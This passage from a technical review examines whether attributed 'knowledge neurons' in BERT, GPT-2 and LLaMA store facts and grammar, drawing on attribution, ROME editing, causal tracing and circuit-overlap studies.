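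The results on layers also differ between models. In BERT, the neurons for agreement and for facts are both mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues rightly argue that the location of Dai and colleagues' neurons is not special to facts. They also take the result as evidence against the view that models process syntax in lower layers than meaning. This argument is weaker because attribution tends to favour neurons near the output. And in GPT-2, 21 of the 30 neurons listed for the basic determiner test are in the first layer.

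### Different neurons for plural determiners, verbs and nouns

The appendix lists the neurons for each kind of agreement. In BERT, they change with the word that is missing:

| Missing word | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner: "Carl cures __ horses" | 2096 | 1094 |
| Verb: "Jeffrey __ criticized Donald" | 455, 153, 1541 | 1073, 1307 |
| Noun before a verb: "The __ crumples" | 1350 | 1178, 2995 |
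| Noun after a determiner: "Craig explored that grocery __" | 34 neurons, including 1350 | 27 neurons, including 1178 and 2995 |

The first and last rows test the same rule, that a determiner and its noun must both be singular or both be plural, but they share no neurons. The last two rows test different rules but share neurons 1350, 1178 and 2995. So the neurons seem to correspond to the kind of word BERT has to produce, such as a plural noun, rather than to the grammatical rule. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which each neuron promotes a fixed set of words.

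The last row also shows that "two neurons for number" applies only to determiners. There are four demonstrative determiners but thousands of nouns, so some of the 61 neurons in that row may be specific to certain nouns or groups of nouns.

The neuron lists for reflexive pronouns overlap in a different way. In BERT, neuron 1712 in layer 9 is on the lists for both feminine and singular pronouns. Since "herself" is both, the neuron may just promote that word.

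The search also found small groups of neurons for subject-verb agreement in the other models. In GPT-2, the same five singular neurons and ten plural neurons appear in all four tests with a missing verb. In LLaMA-2, the only neuron for singular verbs is neuron 566 in the last layer. Two of the four tests put another noun between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", so these neurons don't depend on the subject being next to the verb. Suppressing GPT-2's singular neurons clearly lowered the probability of singular verbs and had almost no effect on plural ones. The effects in LLaMA-2 were smaller, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

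Four of the last-layer GPT-2 neurons on the agreement lists also belong to the group that *Darkness Visible* describes as routing neurons.

### Why BERT usually still gets the answer right

Suppressing the determiner neurons greatly changes probabilities but rarely changes which determiner BERT ranks higher. In the main test, BERT ranks the correct determiner higher in 100% of pairs before suppression and 94.8% after. In the three versions with irregular nouns or adjectives, accuracy falls by only 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

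The poster's figures show how both can be true. If "those" falls to 39% of its original probability and "that" becomes 3.1 times as likely, the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of about eight. If BERT originally assigned "those" a hundred times the probability of "that", it would still assign it about twelve times the probability. The rest of the network must therefore account for most of BERT's preference for the right determiner.

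Changing a few neurons often fails to change a model's answers to factual questions, too. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who used Dai and colleagues' method to give two other models, T5-XL and GPT-J, new answers to such questions. The edits succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 5.2 points for grammar, because Yao and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model gave a particular new answer, whereas the grammar test only requires the model to switch between two words.

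Niu and colleagues take this unreliability as evidence against the knowledge neuron thesis. It does count against the idea that a few neurons hold everything the model needs for an answer. But a weaker claim, that they hold part of it and other neurons hold the rest, would predict both the large changes in probability and the small number of changed answers.

### Editing grammar and facts with ROME

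Niu and colleagues also tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME makes a small, permanent change to the weights of one feed-forward layer, rather than to a neuron's activation, so that the model gives a new answer about a particular subject.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran a sentence through the network normally, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's word vectors, and then restored one part of the network at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve a fact and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence.

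In GPT-2 XL, Niu and colleagues found that grammar doesn't follow the two-stage pattern reported for facts, with feed-forward layers acting first and attention later. For subject–verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention mattering most around layer 25 and the feed-forward parts in layers 30 to 35. For determiners, there was no clear early and late stage. But many individual facts also lacked the two stages, and even the average over facts showed a weaker feed-forward effect in the upper layers. So causal tracing doesn't separate facts from grammar either.

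They then used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL a grammatical mistake. They edited "The authors near the taxi drivers are" so that the model continued with "is". The mistake carried over to "The authors near the dancers", but "The pilots near the taxi drivers" still took a plural verb. The edit had changed the verb for one subject without changing the general rule. This is only one example, and ROME is designed to change what the model predicts for one subject, so the result may reflect ROME's design more than how the model stores agreement.

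For facts, they added two tests of whether an edit affects more than the edited sentence:

- Symmetry: if the capital of Canada is now Rome, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy".
- Synonyms: if Anaxagoras now works in linguistics instead of philosophy, the model should call him a linguist rather than a philosopher.

They used 568 edits for synonyms, and 234 and 703 for the two directions of symmetry. The table shows how often the edits worked and how often they also passed the test.

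| Test | GPT-2 XL: edit / test | LLaMA-2: edit / test |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 99.82% / 52.35% | 100% / 58.36% |
| Symmetry, editing "Ottawa is the capital of __" | 96.37% / 23.71% | 100% / 33.40% |
| Symmetry, editing "The capital of Canada is __" | 99.79% / 25.17% | 100% / 33.64% |

ROME changes the model's output for the edited sentence much more reliably than Dai and colleagues' method, but the change often doesn't extend to related sentences. In one example, the edited GPT-2 XL gave "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache but still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain".

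The symmetry test is rather strict. Making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't stop it from being the capital of Italy, so a model that still answers "Italy" isn't contradicting the edit. A left-to-right model might also store the two directions separately, so editing one would leave the other unchanged even if both were stored knowledge. The synonym test is fairer because a linguist is by definition someone who works in linguistics. Almost half of GPT-2 XL's edits failed that test. Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

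### Later searches for grammar neurons

Three later studies looked for units that handle grammar in newer models, and all three examined larger groups of units than Niu and colleagues did.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) applied a version of knowledge attribution to parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They had GPT-4o-mini complete unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus ten times each, and kept only the sentences where the original next word and all ten completions were the same part of speech (noun, verb, adjective or adverb). For each sentence, they listed the top 5% of neurons in every layer by attribution score. They then took the 100 neurons that recurred most often for each part of speech and used a chi-squared test to remove those that appeared about equally often for all four.

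This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total, spread over all 32 layers. Setting them to zero changed the part of speech of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2%) and smallest for nouns (22.3%).

These figures are evidence that many neurons are involved, though still a small share of the network, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons specialise in grammar. The chi-squared test removed only about a fifth of the candidates, and with thousands of sentences, a neuron can pass it with only a slight preference for one part of speech. Comparing the candidates with random neurons was also a lenient test, because neurons with high attribution scores tend to matter more for any prediction. A better control would be neurons with equally high scores but no preference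 for a part of speech.

In *言語モデルの内部表現における文法情報の局所性について*, a Japanese paper on where language models encode grammatical information, Sato, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested how few of a model's internal values are needed to tell whether a sentence is grammatical. They gave Llama-3-8B the BLiMP sentences and trained simple classifiers on the residual stream at an end marker after each sentence. They call the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates neurons, though these are not feed-forward neurons. Using only the 40 coordinates that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the classifiers reached nearly 85% accuracy.

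For comparison, Sato and colleagues trained other classifiers on random selections from the remaining coordinates. In most layers, it took about six times as many random coordinates, or around 240, to match the best 40. In the upper layers, it took between three and six times as many. So the information is concentrated in some coordinates, but enough of it is spread through the rest that a random 6% of the coordinates does equally well. Sato and colleagues only read the coordinates and never changed them, so the study can't show that Llama uses any of them.

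The largest study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), did change the units it identified. It covers all 67 BLiMP tests and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each test, the researchers compared residual stream activations at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units that differed most, which is 675 to 1,310 units depending on the model. When they split a test's sentences in half and searched each half separately, the two searches shared 63% to 95% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance.

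Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences from the same test by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91 points for Gemma to 0.76 for DeepSeek. The units therefore matter for grammar in most of the models, but these models can do most of the task without them.

Determiner, subject–verb and reflexive agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other areas of grammar. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 tests. In Gemma, a multilingual model, the units for agreement in English overlapped by 10% with those for Russian and by 2% with those for Chinese.

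Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the units respond to meaning. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odder but kept them grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers took this as evidence that the agreement units are mainly syntactic, because the overlap between different kinds of agreement is higher. But the smallest of those overlaps is only slightly higher, at 15.26%, and the agreement units overlap even less with the units for other syntax than with those that respond to word choice.

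Their results appear to conflict with the BERT lists. The units for "that grocery store/stores" and "those/that horses" overlapped by 86%, whereas in BERT the neurons for these two tests had no overlap. However, the two studies used different models and looked for different things. Niu and colleagues looked for neurons that help to produce the missing word, which is a noun in one test and a determiner in the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for units that respond differently once the model has read the whole sentence. By then, the error in both tests is a mismatch between the determiner and the noun. A model could use the same units to detect both errors and still use different neurons to choose a noun and to choose a determiner.

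Of the studies discussed here, only Niu and colleagues tested both facts and grammar, comparing how consistent the neurons were and which layers they were in. The three later studies didn't test facts. Niu and colleagues didn't report whether suppressing neuron 1094 changes the probability of "Dublin", or whether suppressing the neurons for Dublin changes the probability of "those". Their results show that attribution finds neurons for grammar as well as facts, but not whether the neurons it finds for facts also affect grammar.

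## Whether attributed neurons store information or only influence the output

If setting a neuron to zero changes the answer, the neuron helps to produce the answer. To conclude that the neuron also stores the answer, one has to assume that its weights contain the link between, say, Ireland and Dublin. Experiments on the last layer of GPT-2, on untrained models and on edited models all give reasons to doubt this assumption.

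### From changing the answer to storing it

In the key-value reading, a neuron stores the capital of Ireland if its key responds to text about Ireland's capital and its value makes "Dublin" more likely than other cities. A neuron can get a high attribution score without meeting either condition. The table gives invented probabilities for "The capital of Ireland is __" in a model with only four possible answers. Neuron F makes function words less likely, and neuron K makes "Dublin" more likely.

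| Neuron set to zero | "Dublin" | "Cork" | "the" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| K | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.15 |

Both neurons get a score of about 0.20, but only K makes the correct city, "Dublin", more likely relative to "Cork". "Dublin" is four times as likely as "Cork" with or without F, but only about 1.8 times as likely without K.

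Even K may not store the fact, because it may only strengthen an answer that attention or an earlier layer has already added to the residual stream. Setting K to zero has the same effect in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing which answer the residual stream favoured before K's layer.

Broad effects like F's seem to dominate in at least one real layer. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) removed the output of the last feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and measured how the model's predictions changed on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He grouped the tokens by how many of seven usually active neurons were active. The layer changed the predictions most when none were active (a KL divergence of 0.41), but it multiplied the probability of the correct next token by only 1.15 on average. When all seven were active, the divergence was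 0.21 and the layer made the correct token less likely, multiplying its probability by 0.85 on average. He concludes that the layer mainly shifts probability among many words and does little to single out the right one.

He also calls the layer's contribution "noise" where all seven neurons are active. That is too strong, because removing the layer there still raised perplexity by 10.1%, compared with 43.3% where none were active. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, so raising the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers perplexity a lot but barely changes the average probability. The layer probably keeps the model from giving the correct token a very low probability in some cases.

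### Neurons that recur across unrelated facts

Balogh's next paper, *Darkness Visible*, looks at individual neurons in the same layer. It separates 27 neurons with roles he could describe, which he calls routing neurons, from about 3,040 with roles he couldn't. The 27 form four groups:

- Five neurons nearly always become strongly active together. They promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma.
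- Ten mostly make wrong candidates less likely, and some help to complete words that the tokeniser has split.
- Five respond to boundaries in the text. Neuron 737, for example, detects the boundary between paragraphs.
- Seven are active on most text. Neuron 2 responds to words like "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause and is inactive at clause boundaries.

These descriptions are partly guesswork. In the earlier paper, Balogh labelled neuron 2 "general punctuation" and warned that he had no independent validation of the labels.

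He then ran attribution on 20 factual prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", and listed the layer's 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance (20 × 27/3,072). Eight of the routing neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, so they account for at least 6.4 of the 7.3. Three of the eight promote function words and commas, but none is a boundary detector.

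Chance is a lenient comparison, as *Darkness Visible* acknowledges, because attribution selects influential neurons and the routing neurons are influential. The recurrence is better evidence, because if a neuron matters for both "Jupiter" and "Paris", its presence on the list can't show that it stores either answer in particular. Refining would probably keep such a neuron, because attribution would select it for almost any rewording of a fact. The eight neurons resemble the common neurons, including one for punctuation, that Chen, Dejl and Toni deleted from their lists. But about 13 neurons on each list are outside the routing group, and some of them could still be specific to a fact.

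Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. If those neurons stored the answer, zeroing them should have lowered its probability. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh attributes the rise to these neurons pushing the output towards function words, which compete with the answer. For example, "The capital of France is" can continue with "the" or "a" as well as "Paris".

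This result is puzzling, because a positive attribution score means that zeroing the neuron on its own lowers the answer's probability. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could raise that probability only if their effects interacted strongly. Balogh may instead have ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores. His lists would then include neurons that make the answer less likely, and Dai and colleagues' cut-off would have removed those. He doesn't specify which ranking he used, so the 8-point rise is weaker evidence against their method than it first appears.

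Another experiment measured what the model predicts before the layer acts, which is the check needed for neuron K. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the __", the residual stream already favoured "moon". Adding the five function-word neurons moved the prediction towards "the", and adding the rest of the layer moved it back to "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Balogh also tested whether the 3,040 other neurons store the facts. For 160 prompts, he checked whether their summed contributions alone put the right answer in the top ten. They did for 18, including "300,000 km per second", where few other words would fit, but for none of the 15 prompts about capitals.

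*Darkness Visible* concludes that the knowledge arrives through attention. When Balogh removed attention heads, the answer became less likely by 1.4 points. But the residual stream entering the last layer also contains the output of eleven earlier feed-forward layers. Balogh cites a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, which found that feed-forward layers in the middle of a network promote correct attributes of a subject. He suggests that the last layer has a different role because the model has nearly finished its prediction by then. If so, facts could still be stored in the middle layers, and experiments on the last layer would miss them.

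The evidence covers 20 prompts and one layer of a small model. Balogh didn't find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he examined layer 11 of each, and they have 24 and 36 layers. He predicts that their final layers contain similar neurons but hasn't tested this.

Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Dai and colleagues' figures suggest that BERT may differ, since two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 attributed neurons on average. Two of Balogh's lists share at least five on average, based on how often the eight neurons recur. Part of this gap arises because his lists have 20 neurons each, while Dai and colleagues kept about four per fact after refining.

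### Neurons on the lists for both facts and grammar

Four of the eight recurring neurons also appear on the lists for grammatical agreement that Niu and colleagues compiled for GPT-2. Their list for masculine pronouns, such as "himself", consists of neuron 2985 in layer 9 and neurons 17, 1611, 2044 and 2910 in layer 11. The last three belong to the group that promotes function words and commas.

| Recurring neuron in layer 11 | Described role | GPT-2 agreement lists |
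|---|---|---|
| 1611 | Promotes function words and commas | Masculine pronouns |
| 2044 | Promotes function words and commas | Masculine pronouns, singular nouns after a determiner |
| 2910 | Promotes function words and commas | Masculine pronouns |
| 2173 | Makes wrong candidates less likely | Singular verbs |
| 611 | Makes wrong candidates less likely | None |
| 2, 2460, 2600 | Active on most text | None |

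Neither paper makes this comparison, which is valid only if both number their neurons the same way. Both use the smallest GPT-2 and count its 12 layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last in each. Niu and colleagues also count neurons from 0. *Darkness Visible* doesn't state its convention, but the number of matches suggests that it is the same. The agreement lists contain about 20 different neurons from layer 11. About 0.2 of them would be expected in the routing group by chance, compared with the four in the table. Neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 nearly always fire together, so the four matches are closer to two independent ones, but even two would be unlikely by chance.

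A neuron that shifts the probability of many words at once could easily affect both "Paris" and "himself", whereas it is hard to see what stored information would concern both. Neuron 17 isn't in the routing group, but it also appears on lists with little in common, one for masculine pronouns and four for plural verbs.

However, the list for feminine pronouns contains no neurons from layer 11. If neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 influenced every prediction equally, they should be on that list too. They must be somewhat selective, even if not for a fact or a rule of grammar.

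### Attributed neurons before and during training

A model with random weights can't have learned any facts. If attribution finds neurons in it that meet the criteria for knowledge neurons, meeting those criteria isn't evidence that a neuron stores information. *On the Formation of Knowledge Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ariyama, 2024), a master's thesis at Tohoku University, tested this on models saved at different stages of training. It used one model from MultiBERTs, a set of public retrainings of BERT, and Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which predict text from left to right.

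Ariyama searched for the neurons behind single words, which the thesis calls concepts, instead of factual triples. The MultiBERTs prompts were general statements such as "A kitten will grow and become a __", with 4,207 different missing words. The Pythia prompts were questions with 1,406 different answers. A neuron counted only if it passed the 0.2 cut-off on at least half of a word's prompts.

Following Dai and colleagues, the thesis sets two criteria for these neurons. Suppressing them must make the word less likely when it is the right answer, and when the right answer is a different word, suppressing them must not change that word's probability.

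In the fully trained MultiBERTs model, the neurons for most words met both criteria. Setting them to zero most often removed between 50% and 75% of the right word's probability and hardly changed other answers. But the results were nearly the same after 20,000 training steps, which is 1% of the full run. BERT can learn a good deal in 20,000 steps, so this isn't decisive. The smallest Pythia model is more informative, since its neurons met the criteria from step 0, before any training, up to step 5,000. In case the neurons never normally take the value zero, Ariyama also replaced their activations with those from an unrelated sentence, and reached the same conclusions.

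An untrained network could pass this test because every neuron has an output vector, and even a random vector raises the scores of some words more than others. Attribution picks the neurons that happen to raise the target word's score, so suppressing them lowers that score and has no consistent effect on other words.

In MultiBERTs, attribution found hundreds of neurons per word before training and a dozen or so afterwards. Ariyama reads this as a sign that training concentrates the response to a word in fewer neurons. The cut-off could explain part of the drop, because it is relative to the highest score and many neurons pass when none stands out. If the scores in an untrained model follow a bell curve around zero, the highest of 36,864 scores is about four standard deviations above the average, and roughly a fifth of all neurons exceed the cut-off of 0.2 times that score on any one prompt.

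In Pythia, the neurons became less specific as training went on. In the fully trained 70-million-parameter model, suppressing the neurons attributed to one word also lowered the probability of other words when those were the right answers. The two larger models didn't show clear specificity at the end of training either. This is consistent with GPT-2 Small, where many of the neurons that matter for one answer also matter for others.

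A year earlier, Ariyama, Heinzerling and Inui (2023) had come to a different conclusion in *言語モデルの学習における知識ニューロンの形成過程について*, a Japanese conference paper on how knowledge neurons form. They used MultiBERTs with the same number of words and the same thresholds. Early in training, suppressing a word's neurons changed the probability of an unrelated answer by widely varying amounts. After about 400,000 of the 2 million steps, the change was close to zero for nearly every word. They suggested that the neurons at first affect many words and gradually become specific to one.

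The unrelated answer was always "English", in a sentence about the official language of the Solomon Islands, so the change over training could reflect how stable BERT's prediction for this one sentence became. The thesis counts any sentence with a different missing word as unrelated, which may be why the trend disappeared. The 2023 paper also suggests that changing any few neurons may disrupt a barely trained model. Suppressing an equal number of other neurons would test this, but neither study did so.

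Ariyama also found that different words often share neurons in BERT-base, and that a few neurons are shared by more than 100 words. One neuron is shared by "afternoon", "evening", "midday" and "tenth", another by "surgery", "insulin" and "medication", and a third by "blowing", "getting", "judging" and "offspring". Ariyama labels the third "-ing form", but "offspring" is a noun that happens to end in "-ing", so the neuron may respond to spelling rather than grammar.

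The lists also changed during training. Neuron 288 in layer 10 appeared on the list for "Japan" at 300,000 steps, then disappeared, and was on the list again from 1 million steps onward.

The thesis also tests whether attribution favours neurons near the output. Most of the attributed neurons in BERT-base were in the upper layers, but their average score didn't rise steadily towards the top. That doesn't rule out a bias, because the comparison covers only neurons that had passed the cut-off.

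Ariyama suggests that "word neurons" would be a more accurate name, since the search uses only the probability of a word. A model could have neurons that raise or lower the probability of "sound" without having learned anything about sound.

### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

A successful edit might seem to be stronger evidence of storage than the effects of suppressing neurons. Dai and colleagues, for example, changed BERT's answer about Steve Jobs's employer by editing four neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They located facts with causal tracing, which measures whole layers, so their results bear on whether a successful edit is evidence of storage, but not directly on knowledge neurons.

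They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured two quantities at nine of the model's 28 layers:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised)

edit success = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The tracing effect is calculated from the probability of the true answer. In one reported example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and adding noise to the subject's name reduces this to 0.001. If restoring the original feed-forward outputs around one layer raised the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect there would be about 0.51. Edit success is calculated from the probability of a new, false answer. An edit that raised this from 0.02 to 0.90 would score about 0.90.

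If facts were best edited where tracing locates them, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked at almost every layer, so causal tracing had little variation in its success to explain. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it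 still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest in a task that closely resembled causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Many layers could then store a given fact, even though only some do. In their view, causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while processing a sentence, and editing shows where a change can alter the answer, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

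Niu and colleagues agree with this reassessment of causal tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help control it. They argue that current methods fail because they deal only with feed-forward layers, and that researchers need to study the whole circuit, including attention.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a stronger case against using edits as evidence. They adapted language-model alignment techniques to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. In an example where the evidence for localisation looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Their example shows that an edit can succeed at a place with no special role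 in the behaviour, though it concerns a model's general behaviour rather than a fact or a grammatical rule, and it doesn't show that information is never localised. The same caution applies to both ROME's edit of the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" and its edits of capital cities.

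## What the evidence implies for how models hold linguistic knowledge

In BERT, attribution gives similar results for "Dublin" and "those". Niu and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore handle facts and grammar in the same way. That would conflict with an influential view in neuroscience that knowing a language is separate from knowing about the world.

### The argument for a single mechanism

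Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Attribution finds a few influential neurons for a fact.
2. It also finds a few for a point of grammar, with a similar degree of localisation.
3. Both groups are in the same layers.
4. The model therefore handles facts and grammar through the same mechanism.

Niu and colleagues cautiously conclude that recalling facts and applying grammar "may follow the same underlying mechanism". They argue that if the same methods can edit both equally well, choosing "Seattle" over "Rome" for the location of the Space Needle is no different from choosing "is" over "are" after "the apple".

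Steps 2 and 3 hold for BERT but not for GPT-2, where the agreement scores are less consistent than those for facts and many of the agreement neurons are in the first layer. Even if they held for every model, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The search adjusts its threshold to return a few neurons whatever the target, so the similarities could come from the search itself.

The scoring method can also affect which layers the top neurons come from. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) compared several ways of scoring neurons in Llama-7B, which has 32 layers. When they ranked neurons by how much each one raised the probability of the answer, the top neurons were all in layers 23 to 31. When they used the logarithm of the probability instead, they also found top neurons in layers 17 to 22.

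This is because probability hardly moves until the answer is already a strong candidate. A neuron that raises the probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 adds less than 0.001 to it but 6.9 to its logarithm. One that raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.4 but only 1.6 to the logarithm. Dai and colleagues' score also uses probability, but it lets later layers react to the change, so its bias may be weaker.

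"The same mechanism" could also mean two things. One is that facts and grammar use the same kind of operation, in which neurons detect a pattern and add their values to the residual stream. This is close to certain, since every prediction passes through the feed-forward layers. The other, much stronger claim is that facts and grammar depend on the same neurons.

Suppressing the neurons for a full stop would test only the stronger claim, that the same neurons handle punctuation, grammar and facts. If they do, "those" and "Dublin" should also become less likely. If only the kind of operation is the same, the probabilities of both words could stay unchanged, as they would if grammar and facts had separate mechanisms.

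### Token expression patterns

Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store only "token expression patterns", which are regularities in which words the model produces in which contexts, and not knowledge of facts or grammar. Linguists can often describe such a pattern in their own terms, but it doesn't match a rule of grammar or a fact. The paper's main example is the neuron that promotes "scattered" along with "these" and "those".

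Whether an edit shows where a model stores knowledge depends largely on what counts as knowledge. Researchers usually judge an edit by whether it changes the answer, carries over to rewordings and leaves unrelated answers alone. Yao and colleagues added a test of consequences in their 2023 evaluation. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his university in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods passed this test about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rewordings.

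Niu and colleagues also test symmetry and synonyms. They appeal to a principle from philosophy that replacing a term with another for the same thing doesn't change whether a statement is true. But the principle is known to fail for statements about what someone knows. A person can know that a dentist treats toothache without knowing who treats "odontalgia", a medical word for toothache that Niu and colleagues include in their test.

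Their example also shows why a failed edit is weak evidence about the original model. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL passed the synonym test by recommending a dentist for toothache, tooth pain and odontalgia. The edit changed only the answer for toothache, so it failed to install new knowledge. That doesn't show that the old answer rested on mere word patterns, because the model may have stored it in several places, of which ROME changed only one.

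The standard is fairer for grammar, because someone who knows the rule for subject–verb agreement can apply it to any subject. An edit to the rule should therefore affect "the pilots" as well as "the authors". ROME's edit didn't, but this too is evidence about the edit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 29 that is active before forms of the verb "be" in many languages. This neuron doesn't fit easily with the idea of patterns over particular tokens. The words for "be" in different languages can share few letters or neighbouring words, so the neuron must respond to something more abstract than one language's word sequences. It could still promote a fixed list of tokens from all those languages, which would fit Niu and colleagues' account of what a neuron adds to the output.

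If they are right, a full-stop neuron's activity should depend more on how often a full stop follows a phrase than on grammar. Suppressing the neuron would make a full stop less likely after any phrase that often ends a sentence, whether or not the sentence is complete. It would also affect other tokens that tend to appear in the same place, such as an exclamation mark or "and". The crossed test of short, long, complete and incomplete sentences could show this.

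### Formal and functional competence

The best-known version of the opposing view is in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues. The paper separates formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Grammatical agreement is an example of the first, and knowing that Dublin is the capital of Ireland is an example of the second.

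Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Imaging studies show a network of regions that responds to language but not to other kinds of thinking. People with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, can have severe trouble with language while keeping other abilities. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that language models, too, may need separate machinery for language and for other kinds of thinking, which engineers could build in or training could produce.

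Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether training already produces it. They took five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, five formal tasks such as subject–verb agreement, and five functional ones such as naming capitals. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model. They measured this as

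F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score comes from running the model on a sentence with the opposite answer. Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and the model scores 0.8 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.8 on "The key on the cabinet". To test a circuit, they run the first sentence but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the second. If the result is 0.56, F is 0.85, the minimum they accepted.

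They then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is the value of F when one task's circuit is used for another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
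| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Two grammar circuits overlap barely more than a grammar circuit and a reasoning circuit do. Cross-task faithfulness does separate formal tasks from functional ones, but a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. So these models have no single grammar module. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed one group, most functional tasks formed another, and the two tasks about capitals formed a third. This is some evidence that models recall facts and handle grammar separately, but it covers only one type of fact.

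In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer division in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They covered 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, and studied feed-forward neurons as Dai and colleagues defined them. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on two versions of a problem, such as "the key" and "the keys", by the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

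Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. With language neurons disrupted, the models made errors of syntax and word form, but their reasoning stayed largely intact. With physical reasoning neurons disrupted, they wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

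These results count strongly against the idea that one group of neurons does everything. But none of the 46 tasks involves recalling a fact, such as a country's capital, so they don't settle how grammar compares with facts. The scoring method is also biased towards finding separate neurons for each task. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Dai and colleagues compare a neuron's activation with zero, so their method would include this neuron. This may partly explain why the same GPT-2 neurons recur for "Paris" and "Jupiter" in Balogh's lists, while Han and colleagues find so little sharing.

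The scoring can't explain everything, though, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the selected neurons to zero. The neurons that distinguish "is" from "are" therefore do seem to matter little for reasoning. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else.

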